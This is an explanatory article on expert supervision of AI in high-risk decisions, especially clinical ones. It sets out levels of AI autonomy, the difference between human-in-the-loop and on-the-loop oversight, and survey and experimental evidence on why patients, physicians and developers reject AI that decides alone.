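# Expert supervision of AI in high-risk decisions, and why people reject AI that decides alone

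## What is the difference between AI that advises and AI that decides?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays a part in decisions that doctors, judges, loan officers and pilots once made alone. Often the AI advises and a qualified person decides. For example, it marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. In other cases the AI decides, and its output takes effect without a person approving it first. Many people who are happy for their doctor to use AI object when it decides alone. A common response is to put an expert in charge of the AI. How much this protects people depends on what the AI is allowed to do before the expert steps in, and on what the expert can still change afterwards.

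*Decision support* is the usual term for an AI system that informs or advises a person who makes the decision. An AI system has *autonomous authority* when its output takes effect without a person approving that case. The definitions are distinct, but the same product can fit either one, depending on how a clinic sets it up.

### One rash, five levels

Take a program that diagnoses a rash from a photograph. A patient takes the picture with a phone, and the program returns the most likely diagnosis. What happens next can differ enormously, even if the program and its accuracy stay exactly the same. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, sort such arrangements into five levels, which they call a clinical autonomy gradient. For the rash, the levels run roughly like this:

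- A0, informational support: the program shows the doctor photographs of similar rashes and what each one turned out to be. It recommends nothing.
- A1, advisory decision support: the program reports that this is probably ringworm, a fungal infection, and suggests an antifungal cream. The doctor writes the prescription, or doesn't.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: the program fills in the prescription and holds it. Nothing reaches the pharmacy until the doctor has considered this patient and approved.
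- A3, bounded delegated action: the program sends the prescription itself, within limits that someone set beforehand (adults only, say, and creams but no tablets). No doctor approves the individual prescription.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management: the program looks after the rash for weeks. It asks for new photographs, switches the cream if the skin isn't clearing, and ends the treatment when it is.

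Two of the steps between these levels matter more than the others. The step from A1 to A2 crosses what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, where the program starts to prepare actions. At A1 it produces only words, and the doctor who writes the prescription has to think at least a little about drug, dose and patient. At A2 the program has already drafted the prescription, and the easiest thing for the doctor to do is click to approve it. Liu and Liu therefore want the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, which rules out a blanket approval for everything the program drafts that morning.

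Autonomous authority begins at the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, where the program starts to act without approval for each case. At A3, people have still approved the program's limits, but they did so in advance and for patients in general. If the program mistakes an early skin cancer for eczema, no doctor checks the diagnosis before it affects the patient. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the line in the same place, treating drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a report from a US institute that evaluates health technology, says that many health systems are uneasy about going from some human involvement to little or none.

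The levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so a single product can operate at more than one level. The rash program, for example, could send out antifungal cream by itself but only advise on moles. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues (2025) propose a very similar arrangement, in which one system acts alone on some patients' cases and supports a clinician on others, according to criteria that its users fix in advance. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that even a system that is highly capable of acting can hold little delegated authority if a clinician must approve its actions beforehand.

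Liu and Liu hold that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task, so not every product should move up the scale. Their scheme is a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different assessors would put the same system at the same level. Assessors may disagree at the bottom of the scale, where a tool can give advice without being labelled as advising. If nine of the ten "similar rashes" on the screen are ringworm, the tool has in effect suggested that diagnosis to the doctor.

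Grading automation is a much older practice than clinical AI and comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale. On one level, the computer acts if the human approves; on the next, it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The step between these levels is roughly the delegation boundary. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At A1, the rash program automates most of the analysis and none of the carrying out. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, a doctor's job changes from examining rashes to examining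 a program's verdicts on them.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A person is *in the loop* when they must approve each case before the AI's output takes effect. A person is *on the loop* when the AI acts by itself while they monitor it and can step in. The rash program has a doctor in the loop at A2 and a doctor on the loop at A3, provided the doctor is watching. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) uses these terms the same way and adds *out of the loop* for AI that acts with no human review.

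The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines *human in command* as the ability to oversee everything an AI system does, including its wider social and legal effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. A medical director who switches off the rash program after repeated complaints is in command, even without having looked at any of the photographs.

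People don't use these terms consistently. The European Commission counts intervention during the system's design as part of being "on the loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "human in command" with a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, but that researcher looks very much like someone "in the loop". The paper's example of a person on the loop is clearer. An AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes the ones it can't handle to a person, for instance because the side effect may be serious.

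This handover is an *escalation*, in which the AI passes a case to a person because a rule or its own uncertainty requires it. In an *override*, a supervisor steps in to reject or change the AI's output. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, on kidney medicine, recommends settling in advance which actions the AI may carry out automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which it must escalate. But a program that is confidently wrong about a rash may not escalate the case, because its uncertainty is too low. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among the flawed assumptions in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

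Being in the loop can also mean very little. In November 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law that tries to pin down what a real review is, as Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The drafters rule out five substitutes:

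- spot checks, where a clinician looks at some outputs and lets the rest through;
- review that comes too late, when the patient already has the result;
- a purely technical or clerical check, for instance that the program finished its run or that nobody left a field blank;
- silence taken as consent, so that the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing;
- review by someone too overloaded, too rushed or too poorly informed to judge the case at hand.

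Letting the output go ahead unless someone objects is a standard way of being on the loop, so the drafters evidently don't count that as review. The overloaded clinician is a case of *nominal review*, in which a person signs off without the time, information or power to disagree. The draft has three classes of system. "Assistive" systems take no clinical action without a provider's decision, "directive" systems act before a provider reviews but under an approved written protocol, and "integrated autonomous" systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. A clinic may think it runs its rash program at A2, but if one doctor approves several hundred prescriptions an hour, the state may well consider the system autonomous even though a person is in the loop.

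### Who counts as an expert

*Expert supervision* is oversight by someone qualified to make the same decision without the AI. If a program that diagnoses rashes were down, a dermatologist or a family doctor could still make the diagnosis. The engineer who built the program could not, despite knowing far more about how it fails, and neither could a receptionist whose job is to press "confirm". The EDPS says effective oversight may require a background in radiology for a system that looks for disease in MRI scans, or in finance for one that scores mortgage applicants.

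The supervisor needs the authority to disagree with the AI as well as the right qualifications. Kandikatla and Radeljić explain this authority as the independence to question the AI's outputs and treat them as the product of a tool, open to human judgment. The definition does not require the expert to be better than the AI, which leaves a problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in a 1983 essay, which the EDPS quotes, that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

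### What makes a use high-risk

A *high-risk application* is a use in which a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's health, safety, liberty, livelihood or rights. The EU's AI Act applies the same term to a list of uses set out in law. The risk depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether it could be undone.

The European Commission's example of a harmless mistake is an AI system that suggests an unsuitable book. Such mistakes are probably very common, but the reader loses an evening at most and can stop reading at any time. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a more dangerous case, in which an AI system drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient with declining kidney function. The dose looks plausible but may not reflect the hospital's own protocol, a recent adjustment or the trend in the patient's blood tests. An overdose can kill the patient,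 and the damage is harder to reverse than to treat.

So a low error rate does not make a use low-risk. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) classes dispensing medicines as high-risk because errors, though infrequent, can do great harm. It reserves "low-risk" for tasks where the harm is minor and easy to reverse. The likelihood of error still matters, particularly at scale. A program that makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases will make about a hundred in a million cases.

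Reversibility is the least obvious of the three considerations. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) write about AI that physically moves or operates on patients, but their criteria are useful elsewhere too. They ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or make up for it medically, and whether its consequences stay within bounds. A wrong cream for a mild rash does fairly well on all four, because the patient complains when the skin fails to clear and the doctor changes the treatment. A missed melanoma does badly from the start, because nobody may notice the failure until the cancer has spread. The same program is therefore low-risk for one diagnosis and high-risk for another, even though it analyzes the same kind of photograph.

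Risk is also separate from autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats them as two axes, and compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation that patients read before they consent to a trial. An AI system might write both with the same degree of independence, but only a mistake in the explanation could lead someone into a trial they would have refused. By the same reasoning, advice about chemotherapy at A1 can be more dangerous than an automatic prescription for athlete's foot at A3. EDPS guidance (2026) ties supervision to risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where the danger to people's rights is high and lighter ones where it is low. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds that human review does the most good just before a grave or irreversible action, and much less as a formality at the end.

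### When advice works like a decision

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. A doctor shows this bias if they can see the ring-shaped edge of a fungal infection but prescribe for eczema because that is the diagnosis on the screen.

Automation bias can turn a program that formally only advises into one that decides in practice. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS describes the concern that it had effectively become the decision-maker.

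Frequent agreement is weak evidence of this, however, because a careful officer will usually agree with a tool that is usually right. The cases where the tool is wrong are more telling. The EDPS allows that a high rate of agreement may reflect trust in a tool, but it still recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should presume that the system operates autonomously and supervise it accordingly. A clinic whose doctors accept nearly everything the rash program suggests would then have to supervise the program as though it were writing the prescriptions itself.

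## How strongly do people object to AI deciding alone?

Most patients want a doctor to make the final decision, but few want AI kept out of medicine altogether. How much they care is harder to establish. When a survey asks whether a doctor should be involved, people can say yes without giving anything up. Researchers learn more when they make people choose between options where having a doctor involved may mean accepting a worse diagnosis.

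### What a clinician's presence is worth

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, gave 3,000 US adults choices of this kind in December 2024. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a clinic where a booth photographs the rash and an AI system makes an initial diagnosis. They read descriptions of two such visits, picked the one they would prefer and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs, so the study covers 36,000 hypothetical visits.

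The method is a conjoint experiment, in which the options differ in several attributes at once and the researchers set each attribute at random. Here there were six:

- how well the AI performed;
- whether a clinician was present;
- whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the AI;
- whether the Mayo Clinic, a prominent American medical centre, had certified it;
- whether the local hospital had certified it;
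- what participants learned about the data behind it.

Every visit used AI, and every visit cost the same.

For each attribute, Bracic and colleagues report an *average marginal component effect*, which is how much the attribute changes the chance that someone chooses a visit, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. The clinician's effect is the percentage of visits with a clinician that people chose, minus the percentage of visits without one that they chose. The other five attributes vary at random, so they should be about equally attractive in both groups, and the difference comes from the clinician. Because people had to choose exactly half of the visits, an effect of 18.4 percentage points means that they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and about 41% of those without.

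| Attribute of the visit | Compared with | Effect on the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
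| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |

The margins of error are at most 1.5 points either way, and the trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. A clinician's presence had a larger effect than any single certificate, and about the same effect as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to equal to one.

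Adding the effects together gives a rough comparison of whole visits. A clinic that offers AI as good as a general practitioner, with a clinician present, scores 19.1 + 18.4 = 37.5. A clinic that offers AI better than a specialist, with no clinician, scores 32.5. The average participant would slightly prefer the first clinic, even though the second makes better diagnoses. FDA approval for the second clinic's AI would raise its score to 43.6 and reverse the preference.

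These sums assume that the effects can be added together, but the study did not estimate combinations. The first clinic keeps its lead over the unapproved AI that outperforms specialists only if a clinician adds more than 13.4 points when the AI is as good as a general practitioner. The measured 18.4 points is an average over all four levels of performance. A clinician may well add more than that when the AI is worse than a general practitioner and less when it is better, and the first clinic could then lose its lead.

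The ranking of the attributes also depends on the level of accuracy used as the starting point. Wadley, in *The algorithm will see you now?*, a University of Michigan article about the study, reports that accuracy outweighed everything else. That is correct starting from AI that performs worse than a general practitioner, but few clinics would knowingly buy such a system. Starting from AI that matches a general practitioner, improving it to better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, less than the clinician adds.

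The article's headline, that patients refuse AI unless a doctor is nearby, is too strong. People chose between pairs of visits, and in many pairs both visits had a clinician or neither did, which pulls the averages towards 50%. When only one visit had a clinician, the figures imply that people picked it about 68% of the time. In the other third or so of cases, they picked the visit without a clinician, presumably because something else about it was better.

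The study also does not show what participants thought the clinician would do. Bracic and colleagues use the clinician's presence as a stand-in for a human in the loop, but the description said only whether a clinician was "present during the visit", not whether the clinician would check the diagnosis or could overrule it. Some participants may have wanted a clinician to look at the rash too, and others may have wanted someone to talk to. Because every visit used AI, the study also cannot show how many people would rather have seen a doctor who didn't use it.

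### Studies that ask who decides

In a German experiment, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, described a hospital that uses AI to relieve its doctors to 3,030 people drawn from a random sample of the population. In some versions, the AI worked with doctors, who made the decisions and told the patients. In others, the AI decided independently and told the patients itself. Participants rated the arrangement from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (complete rejection).

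For diagnosis, letting the AI decide moved the average rating 0.41 points towards rejection. Doubling the cost of diagnosis had a similar effect, at 0.47. Error rates had a larger effect. Compared with AI that was wrong as often as doctors, support was 0.78 points lower for AI that was wrong more often and 0.70 points higher for AI that was wrong less often. If these effects can be added together, Germans would slightly prefer AI that decides alone and makes fewer mistakes than doctors to AI that works under doctors and makes as many mistakes as they do.

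Calculations from the American experiment slightly favored the opposite conclusion. Both sets of calculations rest on the same untested assumption and the gaps are small, so the disagreement deserves little weight. In both countries, people seem to value a doctor's involvement about as much as a substantial gain in accuracy.

The largest effect in the German experiment was a 0.86-point drop in support when nobody monitored the AI and doctors could not trace how it reached its decisions, compared with AI that was constantly monitored and traceable. Constant monitoring is a looser form of supervision, roughly what a doctor on the loop provides, so people may object more to unmonitored AI than to AI that acts first. But the experiment always varied traceability and monitoring together, so either one could account for most of the effect.

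In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked about 1,000 adults in Denmark to choose between imaginary hospitals whose AI systems differed in six respects, including accuracy. According to Kühne and colleagues, the most important factor was whether physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, followed by whether the AI could explain its decisions. The different rankings in the Danish and German studies may reflect how the studies were designed rather than a difference between Danes and Germans. An attribute looks more important when researchers offer a wide range of it, so accuracy will appear very important in a study that includes very inaccurate AI.

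### What patients want when accuracy is equal

The largest survey of patients removed accuracy from the choice. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. One question asked patients to suppose that an AI was about as accurate as doctors, and to say how they would like a diagnosis to be made. Their answers were:

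- physicians alone: 6.6%;
- AI and physicians together, with physicians making the final decision: 72.9%;
- AI and physicians together, with equal authority: 13.6%;
- AI and physicians together, with the AI making the final decision: 2.5%;
- AI alone: 4.4%.

About 79% of patients wanted a physician to have the final say, and about 7% wanted the AI to have it. Patients were almost as reluctant to have physicians work without AI as they were to have AI work without physicians. Majorities on every continent preferred physician-led diagnosis, from 67% in Asia to 80% in Australia. Support for AI alone was low, though higher in the Global South (7.7%) than in the Global North (2.6%).

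These patients are not a representative sample. Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires or left them in waiting rooms, about half of the patients were visiting radiology departments, and people with no interest in the subject could ignore the questionnaires. The answers also date from 2023, when 72% of the patients reported little or no knowledge of AI. Still, a lead of 79% to 7% is so large that a skewed sample is unlikely to explain all of it.

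Cancer patients, who have more to lose from a wrong decision, have similar preferences. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies with 2,114 patients. Nine of the studies compared care by AI alone, by a physician alone and by both together, and in all nine most patients preferred the combination. In one study of melanoma screening, 166 of 199 patients (83.4%) preferred it. But some patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate than physicians. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, which varied considerably, and patients whose cancer had spread made up less than 5% of the total.

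Acceptance of AI as an aid has limits too. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cui showed 1,762 American adults descriptions of a doctor. People trusted the doctor less, and were less inclined to seek care, if the description mentioned that the doctor used AI. The patients who chose "AI and physicians together" on a questionnaire may therefore be less enthusiastic when their own doctor uses AI.

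### A better chatbot or a worse doctor

*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) examined the conflict between accuracy and human contact in a study in Berlin. It followed 36 patients through the consultation in which they gave informed consent to a hip replacement. For 12 of them, a physician answered their questions. For another 12, the physician typed the questions into ChatGPT and read out its replies. For the last 12, the physician did the same with a version of ChatGPT that drew on the hospital's own document about the operation.

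The patients also compared two imaginary consultations. In one, an AI system such as ChatGPT gave them significantly better information, but they had no contact with a physician. In the other, a physician gave them lower-quality information. All three groups preferred the physician, and using the chatbot did not change their minds.

The preference was fairly weak, however. On a scale where 1 meant a slight preference and 2 a moderate one, the group averages ranged from about 0.6 to 2.3. The same patients agreed strongly that a human doctor's involvement was essential, with averages between 5.5 and 6.65 on a seven-point scale. They seem to have been much surer about wanting a doctor than about accepting worse information to get one.

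The preference was weakest among the patients who used the better chatbot, but this does not show that using it changed their minds. The researchers assigned patients to groups in order of arrival rather than at random, and this group's preference was already weak before they used the chatbot. A physician also stayed in the room and corrected the chatbot's errors, so no patient experienced what the question described, a consultation without a doctor. Patients were also choosing only who would explain an operation, and they might accept a chatbot for that but still object to one that decides whether to operate.

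### How the question changes the answer

In the survey in 43 countries, patients' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Only about 7% wanted AI to have the final say in a diagnosis, but 42.9% agreed that they would trust "a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision" for them, while about 30% disagreed.

The two results are compatible because the questions differed. The question about vital decisions described the AI as highly accurate, while the one about diagnosis described it as about as accurate as doctors. More importantly, one question was about what patients would trust and the other about what they would prefer. Someone can trust the AI and still choose the doctor if both are available. So the 7% probably understates how many people would put up with AI that decides alone, and the 43% overstates how many would like it.

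Health may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Busch and colleagues found that 50.4% of patients in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26.0% of those in very poor health. If this pattern holds generally, surveys of healthy people will underestimate how strongly people facing such decisions object. In the German experiment, though, people who considered their health worse than average were less bothered by AI deciding independently.

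Almost all of these choices were hypothetical. Participants in the American experiment didn't have the rash, and they didn't face a three-month wait for a dermatologist if they turned down the booth. Visits with and without a clinician cost the same, although clinicians' time is expensive and often scarce in practice. Participants also knew exactly how good the AI was and who had certified it, which patients rarely know. The experiments can therefore show what trade-offs people would make when they have all the facts, but not what they do in a real clinic.

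### Do professionals draw the line in the same place?

Patients might want a human in charge because they know little about AI. Software developers can help test this explanation, since many of them use AI every day and can judge its work. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers split the replies into 1,535 answers about particular tasks and placed each on a five-level scale. The scale resembles Liu and Liu's clinical scale, but its lowest level is no AI at all, and its top two are AI that acts unless the developer vetoes it and AI that acts with minimal human involvement.

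In 74% of the answers, developers would not let the AI's work go ahead without their approval. They accepted an optional veto in 10% and full automation in 16%. Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy, but familiarity with AI evidently doesn't remove the wish to approve its work. Years of experience in software made no significant difference.

The amount of AI autonomy developers would accept varied considerably by task. They were most willing to hand over testing and security checks, where the odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were 1.67 times those for ordinary development work such as coding and fixing bugs. Compared with the same development work, the odds were 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 0.33 times as high for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. One developer called mentoring "a human thing that shouldn't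 be handed off to technology". Developers who identified strongly with a task were less willing to give up the final decision, while those who found it demanding were more willing.

About a quarter of the developers' answers therefore allow AI to act without approval, compared with the 7% of patients who would give it the final say. The two groups were asked very different questions, but it makes sense that developers would be more willing to let AI act alone, because a bad software test is easier to undo than a missed cancer.

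The 74% is approximate, partly because the developers never saw the five levels. Three language models inferred a level from each short written answer and settled disagreements by majority vote. Two researchers recoded a sample and agreed closely with the models. About 8% of the answers fell between two levels, and the researchers counted these at the lower one, which makes the developers look slightly more cautious. The developers all worked for one company that promotes AI heavily, so developers elsewhere may well be more reluctant.

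The evidence from doctors is closer to the patients' case, because doctors make the same high-risk decisions. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, surveyed 2,708 physicians across China about AI that prescribes drugs. Asked to choose between a model's clinical efficacy and their own autonomy, 65.8% of the physicians put their autonomy first. The researchers infer that most prefer AI whose prescriptions remain subject to a physician's judgment. That is plausible, but the question also gave doctors a chance to defend their own position, and patients might be less happy with that ranking.

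About 78% of the same physicians still expected to be ready to use prescribing AI within five years, and only 1.7% couldn't think of a suitable place to start. Nearly three quarters would start where standard treatment guidelines already exist, and 55% with decisions about whether to continue a patient's current drug.

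## Why do people refuse to let AI decide?

Whether people accept an AI's decision depends heavily on what it is deciding. In some experiments people choose the algorithm, but in others they choose a human over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Psychologists have proposed several causes of this aversion, some of which reflect real weaknesses of AI, while others have more to do with how people think about doctors.

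### A rule with two conditions

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose a rule to explain why the experiments' results conflict. People prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

Qin and colleagues tested the rule with a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They extracted 442 comparisons between AI and humans and sorted them by the kind of decision. They expressed each comparison as a *Cohen's d*, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual responses vary). A positive d means people preferred the AI.

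When both conditions held, the average d was 0.27. Otherwise it was −0.50. If you picked one person's rating of the AI and another person's rating of the human at random, the AI's rating would be the higher one about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. Qin and colleagues' supplement splits the decisions into four groups, here without eight outliers:

| | No need for personal treatment | Need for personal treatment |
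|---|---|---|
| People think AI is more capable than humans | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| People don't think AI is more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Suppose patients know that a program identifies skin cancer from photographs more accurately than dermatologists do. This meets the rule's first condition, that people believe the AI is more capable. But MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) explains that patients often feel a medical decision requires an understanding of their own circumstances. The second condition, that people see no need for such an understanding, is then not met, so the rule predicts that they will prefer the dermatologist.

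A sales forecast, by contrast, doesn't require personal treatment. To predict how many umbrellas a shop will sell in November, an AI system can compare years of sales and weather records. According to the rule, the shop's manager will prefer the AI's forecast unless she believes she knows her customers better than any software does. In that case, the first condition fails and she will trust a person instead.

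The rule describes averages, and individual studies vary widely. Even when both conditions hold, Qin and colleagues' estimates imply that a new study could easily find a slight preference for the human. The newest article in the meta-analysis dates from 2022, so hardly any participants had used a modern chatbot.

It is also hard to be sure that personal treatment is what matters, because decisions that call for it differ from sales forecasts in other ways. They tend to be more emotional, for example. Qin and colleagues tested whether emotion could replace the need for personal treatment as their second condition and found it a poor substitute. When people thought the AI was capable, they showed no clear preference for a human, even in emotional decisions.

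Privacy is a more serious alternative explanation. A second meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), found lower acceptance of AI in tasks that involve sensitive personal data. Medical decisions usually involve both such data and a need for personal treatment, and Qin and colleagues did not test privacy as a factor.

The first condition is easy to defend, since it makes sense to prefer whoever decides better. Li and colleagues also found that people were considerably more accepting of AI when they thought it was more capable than humans. The second condition needs more explanation, because it leads people to reject the more accurate option.

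### The fear of being treated as an average patient

In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered people a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a doctor would carry it out and 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to *uniqueness neglect*, the concern that AI will overlook what is unusual about a patient. Most people know that AI learns from thousands of other cases. They may accept that it is right about those patients but doubt that it is right about their own case.

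Several follow-up experiments support this explanation. Resistance to medical AI was stronger among people who considered themselves more unique. It disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, or when participants chose for someone else. General distrust of machines does not easily explain the last result, because people who thought the AI incompetent would presumably not want it to treat someone else either.

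Resistance also disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision. Bonezzi therefore advised providers to have physicians "verify and endorse" the AI's recommendations, according to NYU Stern, the business school where he works. This may well win patients over, but a physician who endorses every recommendation without checking it could reassure them just as effectively.

Despite this fear, people in Longoni and colleagues' experiments clearly preferred the automated provider when they knew that it had outperformed the human one. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), the same researchers' reply to critics, describes resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others. Similarly, in the American and German experiments on clinic visits and hospital care, greater accuracy could make up for the absence of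 a doctor.

An AI system can in principle take account of far more details about a patient than a doctor can, but only if it receives them. The program that diagnoses rashes receives only a photograph, which doesn't show that the patient changed washing powder last week. A doctor might ask about that. A patient with an unusual medical history has good reason to worry about a program that never receives it, but less reason to worry about one that has the whole history and a good record with similar patients.

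Research on financial advice suggests that people can notice when advice fits a situation poorly, even if they don't know its source. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants read advice to a person with a financial problem. They thought expert advice fitted the person's situation better than AI advice did (d = 0.39), and that AI advice was more likely to mislead someone who knew little about finance.

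*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a test in which only some participants saw labels showing the source of the advice. Among those who saw no labels, 47.8% ranked the expert-style advice first and 20.7% ranked the AI-style advice first. The figures for all participants were almost the same, so prejudice against the label "AI" can't explain much of the gap. However, these were lay people's judgments, and advice that seems to fit someone's situation may still be bad.

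### Why a machine's mistakes cost it more trust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" in their paper of the same name. Their participants chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were especially reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

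Suppose a doctor and a program each mistake psoriasis for eczema. A patient may think the doctor was tired and will do better tomorrow, but that the program will make the same mistake again. Li and colleagues describe as common in research on algorithm aversion the belief that algorithms err systematically while humans err at random, and that human judgment could therefore be nearly perfect.

The belief is partly true, because a program that a thousand clinics use can repeat one mistake in all of them, while a tired doctor harms only that doctor's patients. This is a good reason to investigate a program after a mistake, but not to replace it with someone who makes more mistakes, as many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did.

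Later work suggests that the aversion depends on people having seen the algorithm fail. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, point out that these participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes. Schaap and colleagues read the 2015 experiments as evidence that errors reduce trust, and doubt that people dislike algorithms by default.

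Second, having a little control over an algorithm makes people more tolerant of it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Participants probably did not need this control to correct the forecasts, because the algorithms in this research generally outperform the people who would adjust them.

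### Can a machine make a moral choice?

Some decisions require a moral judgment as well as a prediction. A hospital with one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it has to decide whose claim is stronger, as well as who is more likely to survive. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) that people objected to machines making such choices in medicine, law, driving and war. Bigman and Gray traced the objection partly to the view that machines can neither fully think nor feel.

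In Li and colleagues' meta-analysis, people also accepted AI less in tasks with a moral side, such as court rulings and hiring. The difference was 0.20 on the same scale as Cohen's d, after accounting for the AI's capability, its role and other features of the studies. Capability had a larger effect, at 0.48, so moral tasks seem to make people more reluctant to accept AI without ruling it out.

Why people reject AI that decides alone is less certain than the fact that they do. Li and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels, who found that people object to algorithms making moral trade-offs because they expect an algorithm to decide by consequences alone. On that account, people object to the way the decision would be made. If the intensive-care program gave the bed to whoever had more years left to live, an elderly patient might object just as strongly to a doctor who followed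 the same rule.

Making AI seem more human does not reliably make people more willing to accept it. In Li and colleagues' analysis, people accepted AI less when it looked or talked like a person, although only 18 of the 287 comparisons involved such systems. Other research found instead that people are almost as willing to follow advice from a humanlike AI as from a human. A blog post, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, quotes that finding and raises the concern that companies already exploit it.

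People sometimes prefer an AI adviser when they would have to reveal something embarrassing. MIT Sloan's *Ideas Made to Matter* reports on experiments in which most people preferred a human financial adviser to an equally competent AI. In one experiment, 965 participants imagined a problem such as heavy credit card debt, with either an innocent cause, such as unavoidable medical bills, or an embarrassing one, such as frivolous spending. The preference reversed when people would have to reveal an embarrassing cause. Patients with an embarrassing condition, such as a rash, might also prefer showing it to a camera.

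Whether a machine without feelings makes worse moral decisions is a separate question from whether people want it to make them. A program doesn't need sympathy to spot a melanoma accurately, but deciding whether an 85-year-old should have it removed is harder to do well without understanding what the operation would mean to that patient.

### Do people understand their doctors any better?

People often complain that nobody can see how AI reaches its conclusions. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people do find algorithms hard to understand, which makes them reluctant to use medical AI. But they also found that people overestimate how well they understand a human doctor's decisions.

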